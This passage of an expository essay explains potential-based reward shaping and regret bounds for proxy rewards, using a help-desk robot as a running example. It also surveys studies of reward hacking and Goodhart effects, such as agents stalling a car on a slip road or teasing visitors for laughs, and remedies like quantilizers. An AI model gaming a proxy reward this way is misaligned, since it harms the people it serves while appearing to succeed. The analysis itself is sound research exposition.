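The proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

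[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and Φ(sₙ) cannot grow to compensate because there are only finitely many states. The shaping rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. If J(π) is a policy's expected return under the task reward and J′(π) its expected return under the shaped reward, then

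J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best one stays best. The equation also shows that shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies and the gaps between them, which is more than the theorem requires. A policy that falls 0.02 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.02 short under the task reward. This is useful because real agents rarely reach the optimum.

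The argument for necessity is similar. Suppose every route from each state s collected the same total shaping reward, B(s). The first step of any route must then contribute B(s) − γB(s′), which is potential-based with Φ = −B. So if F is not potential-based, two routes from some state must collect different totals. If the task reward slightly favours the route with the smaller total, adding F makes the other route better.

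The necessity half applies when a shaping reward has to work in an unknown environment. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes, states that if the transitions can be arbitrary, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In a particular environment, other shaping rewards can also leave it unchanged.

### The calculation for the help desk

Suppose a visitor is waiting with a locked account. At each step, the robot can either "resolve", which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the visit, or "chat", which earns nothing and keeps the visitor there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, resolving at once is worth 1, chatting once and then resolving is worth 0.9, and chatting forever is worth 0.

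Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each chat, perhaps because visitors seem to enjoy it. Chatting forever earns

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2,

which is twice what resolving earns. For a bonus of b, endless chatting is worth 10b, so any bonus above 0.1 reverses the choice. The designer would have to know the discount factor and the value of a solved problem to see that 0.1 is the limit.

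Instead, she could give the waiting state a potential of 0.5 and the end of the visit a potential of 0. Resolving now brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, for a total of 0.5. Each chat brings 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so endless chatting has a discounted total of −0.5.

| Policy | Task reward only | Bonus of 0.2 per chat | Potential of 0.5 for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve at once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
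| Chat once, then resolve | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Chat forever | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

The potential lowers every entry in the first column by 0.5, so resolving still beats endless chatting by 1. The gap would be the same with any other potential for waiting, even a badly chosen one.

The designer can also reward smiles in this form. Suppose a waiting visitor has a potential of 0.5 while she smiles and 0 while she doesn't, and the end of the visit also has a potential of 0. A joke that makes her smile adds 0.45 to the robot's reward. Each further step of smiling subtracts 0.05, and the step on which she stops subtracts 0.5. If she stops on the next step, the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which cancels the gain. The robot gets immediate feedback that the joke worked, but it can't increase its total reward by telling one joke after another. It also earns the same for helping a reserved man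 who nods as for helping a talkative man who beams, provided both arrive without a smile and get the same help equally quickly. For a designer worried about over-prescription, this is the most valuable part of the result, because a narrow view of good manners can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

How much a potential helps depends on how well it is chosen. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested setting Φ(s) to the return that an optimal agent would earn from s. At the help desk, that return is 1 in the waiting state and 0 in the end state. Resolving then scores 0 and every chat scores −0.1, so the robot can see the cost of delay after a single step. Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can be enough. In a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, the 1999 experiments estimated the remaining cost as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Forbes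 and colleagues report that shaping with such a potential sped up learning in a grid with a series of goals to reach.

### Where the guarantee lapses

The cancellation relies on the last potential disappearing. In training runs that stop after N steps, the return includes an extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence through the state it ends in.

If the end of the visit at the help desk has a potential of e instead of 0, resolving is worth 0.5 + 0.9e, while endless chatting is still worth −0.5. The robot therefore prefers to chat forever if e is below about −1.11. A designer might choose such a value because she considers an empty desk a bad state.

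A high final potential can also do harm. Suppose a visitor who leaves laughing has a potential of 1.2, one who leaves with a neutral face has a potential of 0, and the robot can make people leave laughing with their accounts still locked. Doing that is worth 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.58, more than the 0.5 for resolving the problem of someone who leaves with a neutral face. Designers can easily make this mistake because they want visitors to leave happy. Forbes and colleagues describe Grzes's 2017 remedy, which sets the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, wherever it ends. The robot then loses whatever it gained by making the visitor laugh.

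The theorem also covers γ = 1, but *Policy invariance under reward transformations* then requires that every policy reach an end state with certainty and that this state have a potential of zero. Endless chatting breaks the first requirement. With γ = 1 and a potential of 1.5 for waiting, resolving is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Each chat leaves the potential unchanged and earns 0, so chatting forever is worth 0 and is the better policy. If every visitor eventually lost patience and left, the robot would lose the 1.5 in either case, and resolving would again be the better policy.

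Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state need a correction. They are useful because advice is often about actions (resolving is good, chatting is bad). Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan showed in 2003 that each action's value then falls by that action's own potential, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Suppose the designer gives resolving a potential of 0.5 and chatting 0. Resolving at once now scores 0.5, while chatting once and then resolving still scores 0.9, because only the first action's potential is subtracted. A robot that compared these scores directly would put off the repair, although the designer meant to encourage it. Adding the potentials back gives 1 and 0.9, so the robot correctly chooses to resolve at once.

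Most people would rather not think in potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any advice expressed as a reward and learns a matching potential during training. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) showed that this is false. Even if the potential starts at zero, the agent has learned a nonzero potential by the time it chooses an action, and the method never adds that potential back.

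The chat bonus shows how the conversion goes wrong. If the advice is 0.2 per chat and the robot keeps chatting, the learned potential for chatting settles at −2, since −0.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2. The shaping reward for each further chat is then 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. This is the same as the original bonus, so chatting forever is again worth 2.

The 2015 experiments had not revealed the problem because they used good advice. In one of them, an agent crossed a 20-by-20 grid to the bottom right corner and earned an extra point for each move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this test and also found faster learning. When they added the missing correction, the advice stopped changing the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own, simpler method starts with the advice at full weight and steadily reduces that weight to zero, so the last part of training uses only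 the task reward. With the 0.2 bonus, resolving becomes the better choice once the weight falls below one half, and the robot then needs enough training to unlearn the chatting.

### The theorem in current practice

Recent work has mostly concerned *intrinsic motivation*, rewarding an agent for exploring, for example by visiting unfamiliar states. These rewards change over time and depend on everything the agent has seen, so they don't fit the 1999 form. They also cause familiar problems, as when an agent rewarded for visiting places where it could not predict what would happen next got stuck in front of a screen showing random images. The 2024 method of Forbes and colleagues lets the agent collect exploration rewards during the episode, then subtracts them all, suitably discounted, at the last step. A variant subtracts each reward after a fixed delay.

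These methods keep the best policy, but they can make it harder to find. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely earns any points without help. Neither the subtraction methods nor Behboudian's declining weight beat the plain exploration bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Part of the reason may be that a deduction at the end of a long episode arrives thousands of steps after the behaviour it cancels.

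Their alternative relies on the proviso in the necessity half, which lets an agent that knows something about its environment use shaping rewards that are not potential-based. The method alters the added reward only if it would change which action is best, and then just enough to prevent that. At the help desk, chatting first delays the solution by one step and lowers the return by 0.1. The method therefore leaves a chat bonus of 0.05 alone and trims a bonus of 0.2 to just under 0.1. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method did better than the plain bonus. However, the exact rule uses the true values of the actions, which the agent is still trying to learn. In practice the method uses the agent's current estimates, so the protection can fail where those are wrong.

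Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods in which the reward adapts during training. The classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time, as long as each state's potential is taken from the time the agent reached it. Modern training software can break this condition. For example, many agents learn from stored experience, and if the software computes some rewards from an old potential and others from a new one, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma also considers it unresolved how quickly a reward can adapt before learning becomes unstable. A social robot whose added rewards come from a changing model of human emotion would face both problems.

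### When the other person is learning too

The proof assumes that the environment responds to the robot with fixed probabilities, but people get used to a robot and change how they treat it. One way to extend the result is to use game theory and treat the person as a second player with her own policy and rewards.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other players keep their policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and by the original theorem, shaping doesn't change her best policies in it.

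A game can have several equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the players reach. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this with two learning programs that played the prisoner's dilemma for 40,000 rounds. Each program earned 3 per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 4 and the other earned nothing. The programs remembered only the previous round. Under these rules, two players who always defect are in equilibrium. So are two players who follow Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Pavlov leads to lasting cooperation, so the researchers used its long-run values as one program's potential.

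Babes and colleagues ran each pairing 1,000 times and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. With two unshaped programs, the average payoff was 1.51 at the 25th percentile of runs and 2.78 at the median. When one program had the shaping reward, its average payoff was 2.25 at the 25th percentile and 2.79 at the median. Shaping therefore made bad outcomes less common but hardly changed the typical one. The researchers describe this as consistent cooperation, with payoffs of around 3 at every percentile, which overstates the 25th-percentile result of 2.25.

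Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped program still learned to defect and earned a median of 3.97 per round, the same as the unshaped program. The theorem predicts this, since defecting is the best response to such an opponent. For this kind of learning program, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of what each state is worth. The shaped program started with estimates that favored cooperation, which lasted only if the rewards it received supported them.

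Something similar could happen at a help desk. The robot can open with a menu or with "What happened?", and visitors can answer in keywords or explain their problem in full. If visitors have learned to use keywords, the menu works best, and if the robot always shows a menu, visitors do best to use keywords. The open question and full explanations can reinforce each other in the same way. A potential that favours states in which the robot has recognised a keyword leaves both arrangements stable, but it could tip the first few weeks towards keywords, and the habit might then persist. The designer's view of a good conversation can therefore affect which arrangement visitors end up with, even if the task reward is sound and the potential is correct. It is uncertain how strong this effect would be with people. In the prisoner's dilemma it depended on learning speeds, and the shaped program adapted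 to the opponent if the opponent learned too slowly. A student who visits the help desk twice a year may also learn slowly.

### Accepting a stated loss

Sometimes a designer wants social considerations to change the best policy, within limits. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, study a robot that works with one person for N rounds. Earlier studies had found that a robot that maximises task reward can lose its partner's trust, and may even deceive her, while one that maximises trust does the task less well. Guo and colleagues therefore add a potential-based reward for trust and leave the potential above zero at the final round. This keeps the extra term that Grzes removed, which rewards the robot for still having its partner's trust when the work ends.

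The size of the term limits what this can cost. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy under the combined reward. The loss in task reward from following π′ is at most ε if

E[Φ(final state under π′)] − E[Φ(final state under π*)] ≤ ε / γᴺ.

The proof again uses the telescoping sum. Under the combined reward, π′ scores at least as well as π*, so a higher final potential must offset any loss on the task. The loss therefore can't exceed the discounted gap between the two final potentials. With ten rounds and γ = 0.9, a designer who will accept a loss of 0.1 can meet the condition by keeping the potentials of all possible final states within about 0.287 of one another.

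This gives the designer a bound on regret, measured by the task reward, before the robot meets anyone. Few of the social rewards described so far have a comparable guarantee. Guo and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and found that it increased trust with little loss in task performance. The bound depends on the person having a fixed way of reacting to the robot, and the simulation calculated trust by counting the robot's successes and failures. Real people may also trust a robot because it sounds confident, and a robot could exploit that without performing better.

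### What the theorem doesn't protect

All these guarantees preserve whichever policy is best under the task reward, even if that policy is a bad one. Suppose the university had included the 0.2 per chat in the task reward. Endless chatting would then be worth 2 and resolving would be worth 1. A potential of 0.5 for waiting lowers both values by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.5, so endless chatting is still the best policy and the robot still never resets a password.

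Potential-based shaping keeps the hints from over-prescribing, but it cannot correct over-prescription in the task reward. A point for each unlocked account favours the thirty-second reset over the ten-minute lesson that would have kept the student from coming back. The designer could give a high potential to states in which the student understands the recovery method, but if the potential is zero at the end of the visit, the reset remains the best choice. To make the robot teach, she has to change the task reward or, as with trust, accept an addition that alters the best policy.

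Rewriting social signals as a potential also wouldn't help a robot that has no separate task reward, such as the children's tutor. With a task reward of zero, every policy has the same expected return, −Φ(s₀), so training would not favor teaching over ignoring the children.

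## How far the best policy for a proxy can fall short

Preserving the best policy for the task reward helps little when that reward is itself a proxy. The designer then needs a bound on regret under the true reward. Such bounds exist, but each depends on a fact about the proxy that is hard to find out.

### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ by at most ε at every step, in every situation and for every action. Over a whole run, a policy's two expected returns can then differ by at most

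ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives this as a standard lemma, with an extra term for errors about how the environment behaves. That term is zero here, because the robot meets the same visitors under either reward.

Let π\* be the policy with the highest true return and π̃ the one with the highest proxy return. Then

J_true(π\*) ≤ J_proxy(π\*) + ε/(1 − γ)
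≤ J_proxy(π̃) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ J_true(π̃) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and last lines follow from the lemma, and the middle one holds because π̃ is the best policy under the proxy. Regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the proxy can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one at the same time. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* use the same step to bound the loss from planning with an inaccurate model.

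With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the robot loses at most a fifth of it. This share is the same for other discount factors. With γ = 0.99, for example, the bound is 20 out of 100. Once ε reaches 0.5, the robot could lose the entire return without exceeding the bound.

The loss can come close to the limit. Suppose a step of work on the visitor's problem is truly worth 0.59 and a step of chat 0.41. If the proxy undervalues work by 0.1 and overvalues chat by 0.1, it scores work at 0.49 and chat at 0.51. The robot then chats forever and loses 0.18 per step, or 1.8 in total.

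In other cases, such as a proxy that adds the same number of points to every step when all visits are equally long, the bound is far too pessimistic. The distances in *STARC* (2023) avoid this problem by measuring how differently two rewards rank policies. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, a distance near 0 means the rankings are nearly the same, and a distance near 1 means they are nearly opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, which means the two are roughly unrelated. The distance is 0 if a proxy differs from the true reward only by an added potential-based reward. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small, and a large distance means that it is not. However, the designer can't calculate the distance without the true reward.

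### Why a good sample does not supply the bound

A designer usually has a sample of interactions in which she can compare the proxy with people's judgements. Kingsford's correlation of 0.491 is evidence of this sort, but even a much higher correlation would not provide an ε.

Suppose half the steps in a human clerk's visits are useful and have a true reward of 1, and the other half have a true reward of 0. The proxy matches the true reward on 199 of every 200 steps. On the remaining step, the clerk teases someone, who laughs nervously, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.99.

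A robot trains on this proxy. The best honest service is useful on 80% of steps, while teasing draws a laugh on every step. With γ = 0.9, honest service has a return of 8 under either reward. Constant teasing has a return of 10 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward, so the robot teases everyone, and its regret under the true reward is 8.

The average error in the sample was only 0.005, but the largest error was 1, and the robot can choose to spend all its time where the error is largest. A small average error is still useful if the trained robot's behaviour resembles the sample, because the average error grows at most K-fold if no situation becomes more than K times as common. For this reason, the regret bound in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) multiplies the average distance between two rewards by K/(1 − γ). In this example, teasing went from one step in 200 to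 every step, so K is 200 and the average error rises from 0.005 to 1.

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error guarantees low regret for a given source of data, but that for any fixed error, some realistic sources of data allow high regret. If the clerk had teased people in every fifth step, an average error of 0.005 would have meant that the proxy over-rewarded teasing by at most 0.025. Because he teased them in only one step out of 200, the same average error allows the proxy to over-reward teasing by a whole point. A designer who collects her sample from polite, competent people will have the least data on the behaviour she should worry about.

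### Ten minutes of help and rapport

A proxy can also mislead the robot by leaving something out, even if everything it measures is accurate. Suppose the robot spends h minutes of a ten-minute visit solving the problem and r minutes building rapport. The visit's true value is √h + √r, so each additional minute of either adds less than the one before. The proxy includes only √r.

| Minutes of rapport | Minutes of help | Proxy | True value |
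|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts with two minutes of rapport improves the visit by adding more, up to five minutes. Past eight minutes, visitors are worse off than they were with two. The tenth minute adds 0.16 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 0.84, because it replaces the last minute of help. The robot's final regret is 1.31, or 29% of the best possible value.

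*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omissions generally have this effect under certain assumptions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum value. The proxy increases with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This is why help falls to zero minutes in the example.

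Their main theorem shows that optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. An attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and, for every level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and the benefit of more of any one, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero.

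The help-desk visit never gets that bad, because minutes can't go below zero, so the visit is always worth at least 3.16. How large a loss a social reward risks therefore depends on what it omits. A count of smiles omits the help a visitor came for, her privacy, and her willingness to ask anyone for help again. Omitting the help can lose her at most that help, but the damage from omitting either of the other two can go well beyond one visit.

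Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the total across all four lower than at the start.

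The theorems assume that the attributes compete for resources, which is only partly true of conversation. A friendly opening may help a nervous student explain her problem properly, so the first minute of rapport could shorten the help she needs by a minute. But if the agent spends ten minutes on rapport, it still has no time left to help with her password.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Some omissions are harmless, as in the earlier case of the robot that cleans three rooms. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot can act randomly, a proxy will rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

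Their argument applies to a robot that can randomise over whole visits. Suppose both the true reward and the proxy rank teaching a student to recover her account highest and teasing her lowest. On a scale from 0 for teasing to 1 for teaching, a quick password reset scores 0.8 under the true reward and 0.6 under the proxy. A robot that teaches with probability 0.7 and otherwise teases scores 0.7 under both, so the proxy ranks it above the reset while the true reward ranks it below. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy has the same score on this scale under both rewards.

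With more work, the proof extends to robots that randomise each action separately. It also covers the set of all policies that come close to the best proxy score, so ignoring policies that score badly doesn't help.

The theorem is about whether a reversal exists, however small. In the example, moving from the reset to the random policy loses only 0.1. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Some reversals involve complicated behaviour that earns little from the proxy, and a robot is unlikely to discover such behaviour in training. The theorem means that a designer can't guarantee a smile count is perfectly safe, but it doesn't measure how much visitors would lose.

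Skalse and colleagues show that if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward. For a help-desk robot with four fixed scripts, the designer could compare all six pairs of scripts. However, writing fixed scripts requires the detailed design that Kingsford wanted to avoid.

Even with a finite list, a safe proxy can become unsafe when the owner's values change. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives one point for each room. This proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of two selections of rooms. If cleaning the kitchen becomes worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

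### How often optimisation turns harmful

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimises a proxy harder. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, drew pairs of random rewards for them, and blended the two rewards in each pair to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

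The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for social robots, because their designers don't choose rewards at random. The other 80.7% of proxies weren't necessarily good, either. For example, an over-prescriptive reward that limits a robot to one mediocre way of interacting shows no decline, but its regret may be large.

The study also offers a geometric explanation. Each policy can be represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Inside the solid, training can move the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it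 has to slide along it, which may lower the true return.

A two-dimensional version shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has eight minutes, a unit of help takes 0.8 minutes, and a unit of rapport takes one minute. The true reward gives one point per unit of either. The proxy gives one point per unit of rapport but only 0.2 per unit of help, so the angle between the two rewards is about 34 degrees.

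Starting from an idle robot, training adds five units of rapport for each unit of help. The robot's time is fully used at about 6.9 units of rapport and 1.4 of help, when the true value is 8.3. The robot can still raise its proxy score by swapping help for rapport, so it ends with eight units of rapport, no help and a true value of 8. The best policy was to provide ten units of help, for a true value of 10. Most of the loss comes from favoring rapport over help from the start, and only 0.3 comes from the final swap.

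### More capable agents

If harm appears only after enough optimisation, a better learner may get worse results from the same reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID response, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and trained agents on them, varying the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations in some environments.

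For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward, and in four of those cases the decline was sudden. One proxy rewarded high average speed on a motorway, although the true aim was to shorten journeys. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road by slowing the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which tests of only the small networks would not have revealed. Traffic on the motorway flowed faster, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

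Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by type of fault. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and one of these caused a decline. Another four measured something other than what was intended, such as speed instead of journey time, and three of these caused a decline. The ninth proxy, which monitored only part of the road, also caused a decline. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a reward for smiles instead of solved problems resembles the second group, which did worse than the first.

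Here too, a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent bad results. The two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent did badly, and the correlation usually stayed high after training.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints.

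The insulin results also depend on which reward is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues' proxy was the patient's health risk, and their true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so they count as failures in this experiment. *Correlated Proxies* later used the same kind of simulation, but took health as the true reward and a measure that favoured cheaper insulin as the proxy.

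These experiments support the claim that a faulty reward can become more harmful as agents improve. But none of them involved real people, so they don't show how often that happens when visitors can complain or walk away.

### Limiting how far the robot optimises

A designer who can't perfect the proxy can still limit how hard the robot pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several such proposals among the remedies for misspecified objectives.

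One remedy is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They stop training when the proxy return gained per unit of distance the policy moves falls below sin θ times the proxy's magnitude. In the eight-minute example, this threshold is 0.57. Training gains 1.02 per unit of distance until the eight minutes are used up, but moving along the face would gain only 0.47, so training stops there, with a true value of 8.3. This avoids the decline but leaves the robot 1.7 points short of the best policy.

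In experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. A designer who underestimates the angle may get no protection, and estimating it requires some way of checking the true reward, such as expert judgement.

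Another remedy is to keep the robot close to a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for this approach. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy encounters. For any new policy that stays within those situations,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Both gains are per-step averages relative to the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the trusted one in how often it takes each action in each situation. It is an average of ratios between these frequencies, so it grows quickly when something rare under the trusted policy becomes common under the new one.

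In the example of the clerk's visits, the correlation is 0.99. Suppose a robot increases the share of useful steps from 50% to 60% and reduces everything else in proportion. Then χ² is 0.04, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.086 points per step. The actual gain is 0.1. For the robot that always teases, χ² is 199, and the theorem allows a loss of about half a point per step, which matches the actual loss to visitors. In practice, the designer subtracts a penalty based on χ² from the proxy return, so that the robot departs from the clerk's behaviour only when the proxy gain outweighs the penalty.

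*Correlated Proxies* tested such penalties in several simulators, including three of the kinds that Pan and colleagues had used. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands:

| Simulator | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
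| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the trusted policy in all three settings. With the penalty, the agent achieved about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and insulin treatment, but only 11% in the pandemic, where a good policy apparently had to differ more from the trusted one. The penalty results are for the best of several strengths, chosen using the true reward. A designer who can't observe that reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

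The result also depends on what the penalty compares. Language-model training commonly penalises differences between the actions that the old and new policies would take in the same situation. In the insulin simulator, an agent could make a seemingly small change, giving slightly less insulin at each step, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The best result with an action-only χ² penalty was −74.8, slightly worse than the trusted policy's. A help-desk robot that added a small delay to each exchange could do similar damage over a long visit, so its penalty should also take account of the situations its actions lead to.

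The *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, directly limits how far the robot can depart from trusted behaviour. The robot samples many ways of conducting a visit, in proportion to how often the clerk would use each. It then ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top tenth. No kind of visit can then be more than ten times as common as it was under the clerk. If the clerk humiliates one visitor in 1,000, the robot humiliates at most one in 100, however highly the proxy scores humiliation. The robot also can't discover a way of helping people that the clerk would never use.

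Using a trusted policy only to detect problems has been less reliable. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compared an unknown policy's actions with a trusted policy's, and tested them on five tasks. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, while guessing would score 50%.

The designer can also change the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as the base-policy test defines it, but the best policy for the repaired proxy can still have regret.

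Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy as conditions change. At two minutes of rapport and eight of help, further rapport adds value at a rate of about 0.35 per minute and further help at only 0.18, so rewarding rapport is right at that point. At five minutes each, the two rates are equal, and the designer should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the attributes people currently value most increases value if the changes are small enough and the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot might sacrifice a lot of help for a tiny gain in rapport, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

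They also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. In the ten-minute visit, help stays at eight minutes and rapport at two. The visitor loses nothing, but she misses the extra 0.23 that an even split would have given her.

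## Robots trained on hand-written social rewards

Designers of social robots rarely know the true reward, so they can't calculate regret directly. They can instead train a robot on a proxy reward and watch what it does. *Social navigation*, in which a robot has to cross a space full of people without bothering them, is useful to study because researchers publish short, explicit rewards for it.

### What a typical reward pays for

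Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, quote a reward that three earlier systems relied on. At each step, the robot receives:

- 1 if it reaches the goal
- −0.25 if it collides with someone
- −0.1 + d/2 if its distance d from a person is less than 0.2 metres
- 0 otherwise

The reward defines courtesy as staying at least 20 centimetres away from people, so passing someone at 21 centimetres brings no more penalty than passing at five metres. The robot can also rush at a person or cut between two people who are talking without penalty, as long as it keeps that distance. At ten centimetres, the penalty is 0.05 per step, and a step in this study lasts about 0.43 seconds. Spending about two seconds at that distance therefore brings the same penalty as running into someone, which the designers probably didn't intend.

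Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *SocNavGym*, describe a similar reward with a default threshold three times as large, at 0.6 metres. They object that the threshold is arbitrary and that the penalty ignores speed, orientation and what people are doing. For instance, the robot gets the same penalty for approaching someone from behind as from the front, though people don't find the two equally disturbing. It can also interrupt a conversation without entering anyone's personal space.

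A fixed distance can also discourage good behaviour. People in a full lift don't mind standing closer than 0.6 metres. The reward is over-prescriptive because it favours waiting for an empty lift, even when a robot delivering medicine would serve the patient better by getting into a full one.

Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024), in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, object that hand-written social rewards build in unproven assumptions about what is social, since researchers have no agreed definition. They add that inferring the reward from human demonstrations often moves the assumptions elsewhere, because the designer still chooses which features of the scene the reward can use. Their position paper describes a system still in development and includes no tests with people.

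### Turning, stalling and pushing through

Wang and colleagues report that robots trained on hand-written rewards learn unnatural habits, such as frequently turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions. They don't say how often this happens, but it is unsurprising because the reward doesn't penalize turning and the simulated robot can change direction instantly. A person walking behind the robot would find the reversal alarming.

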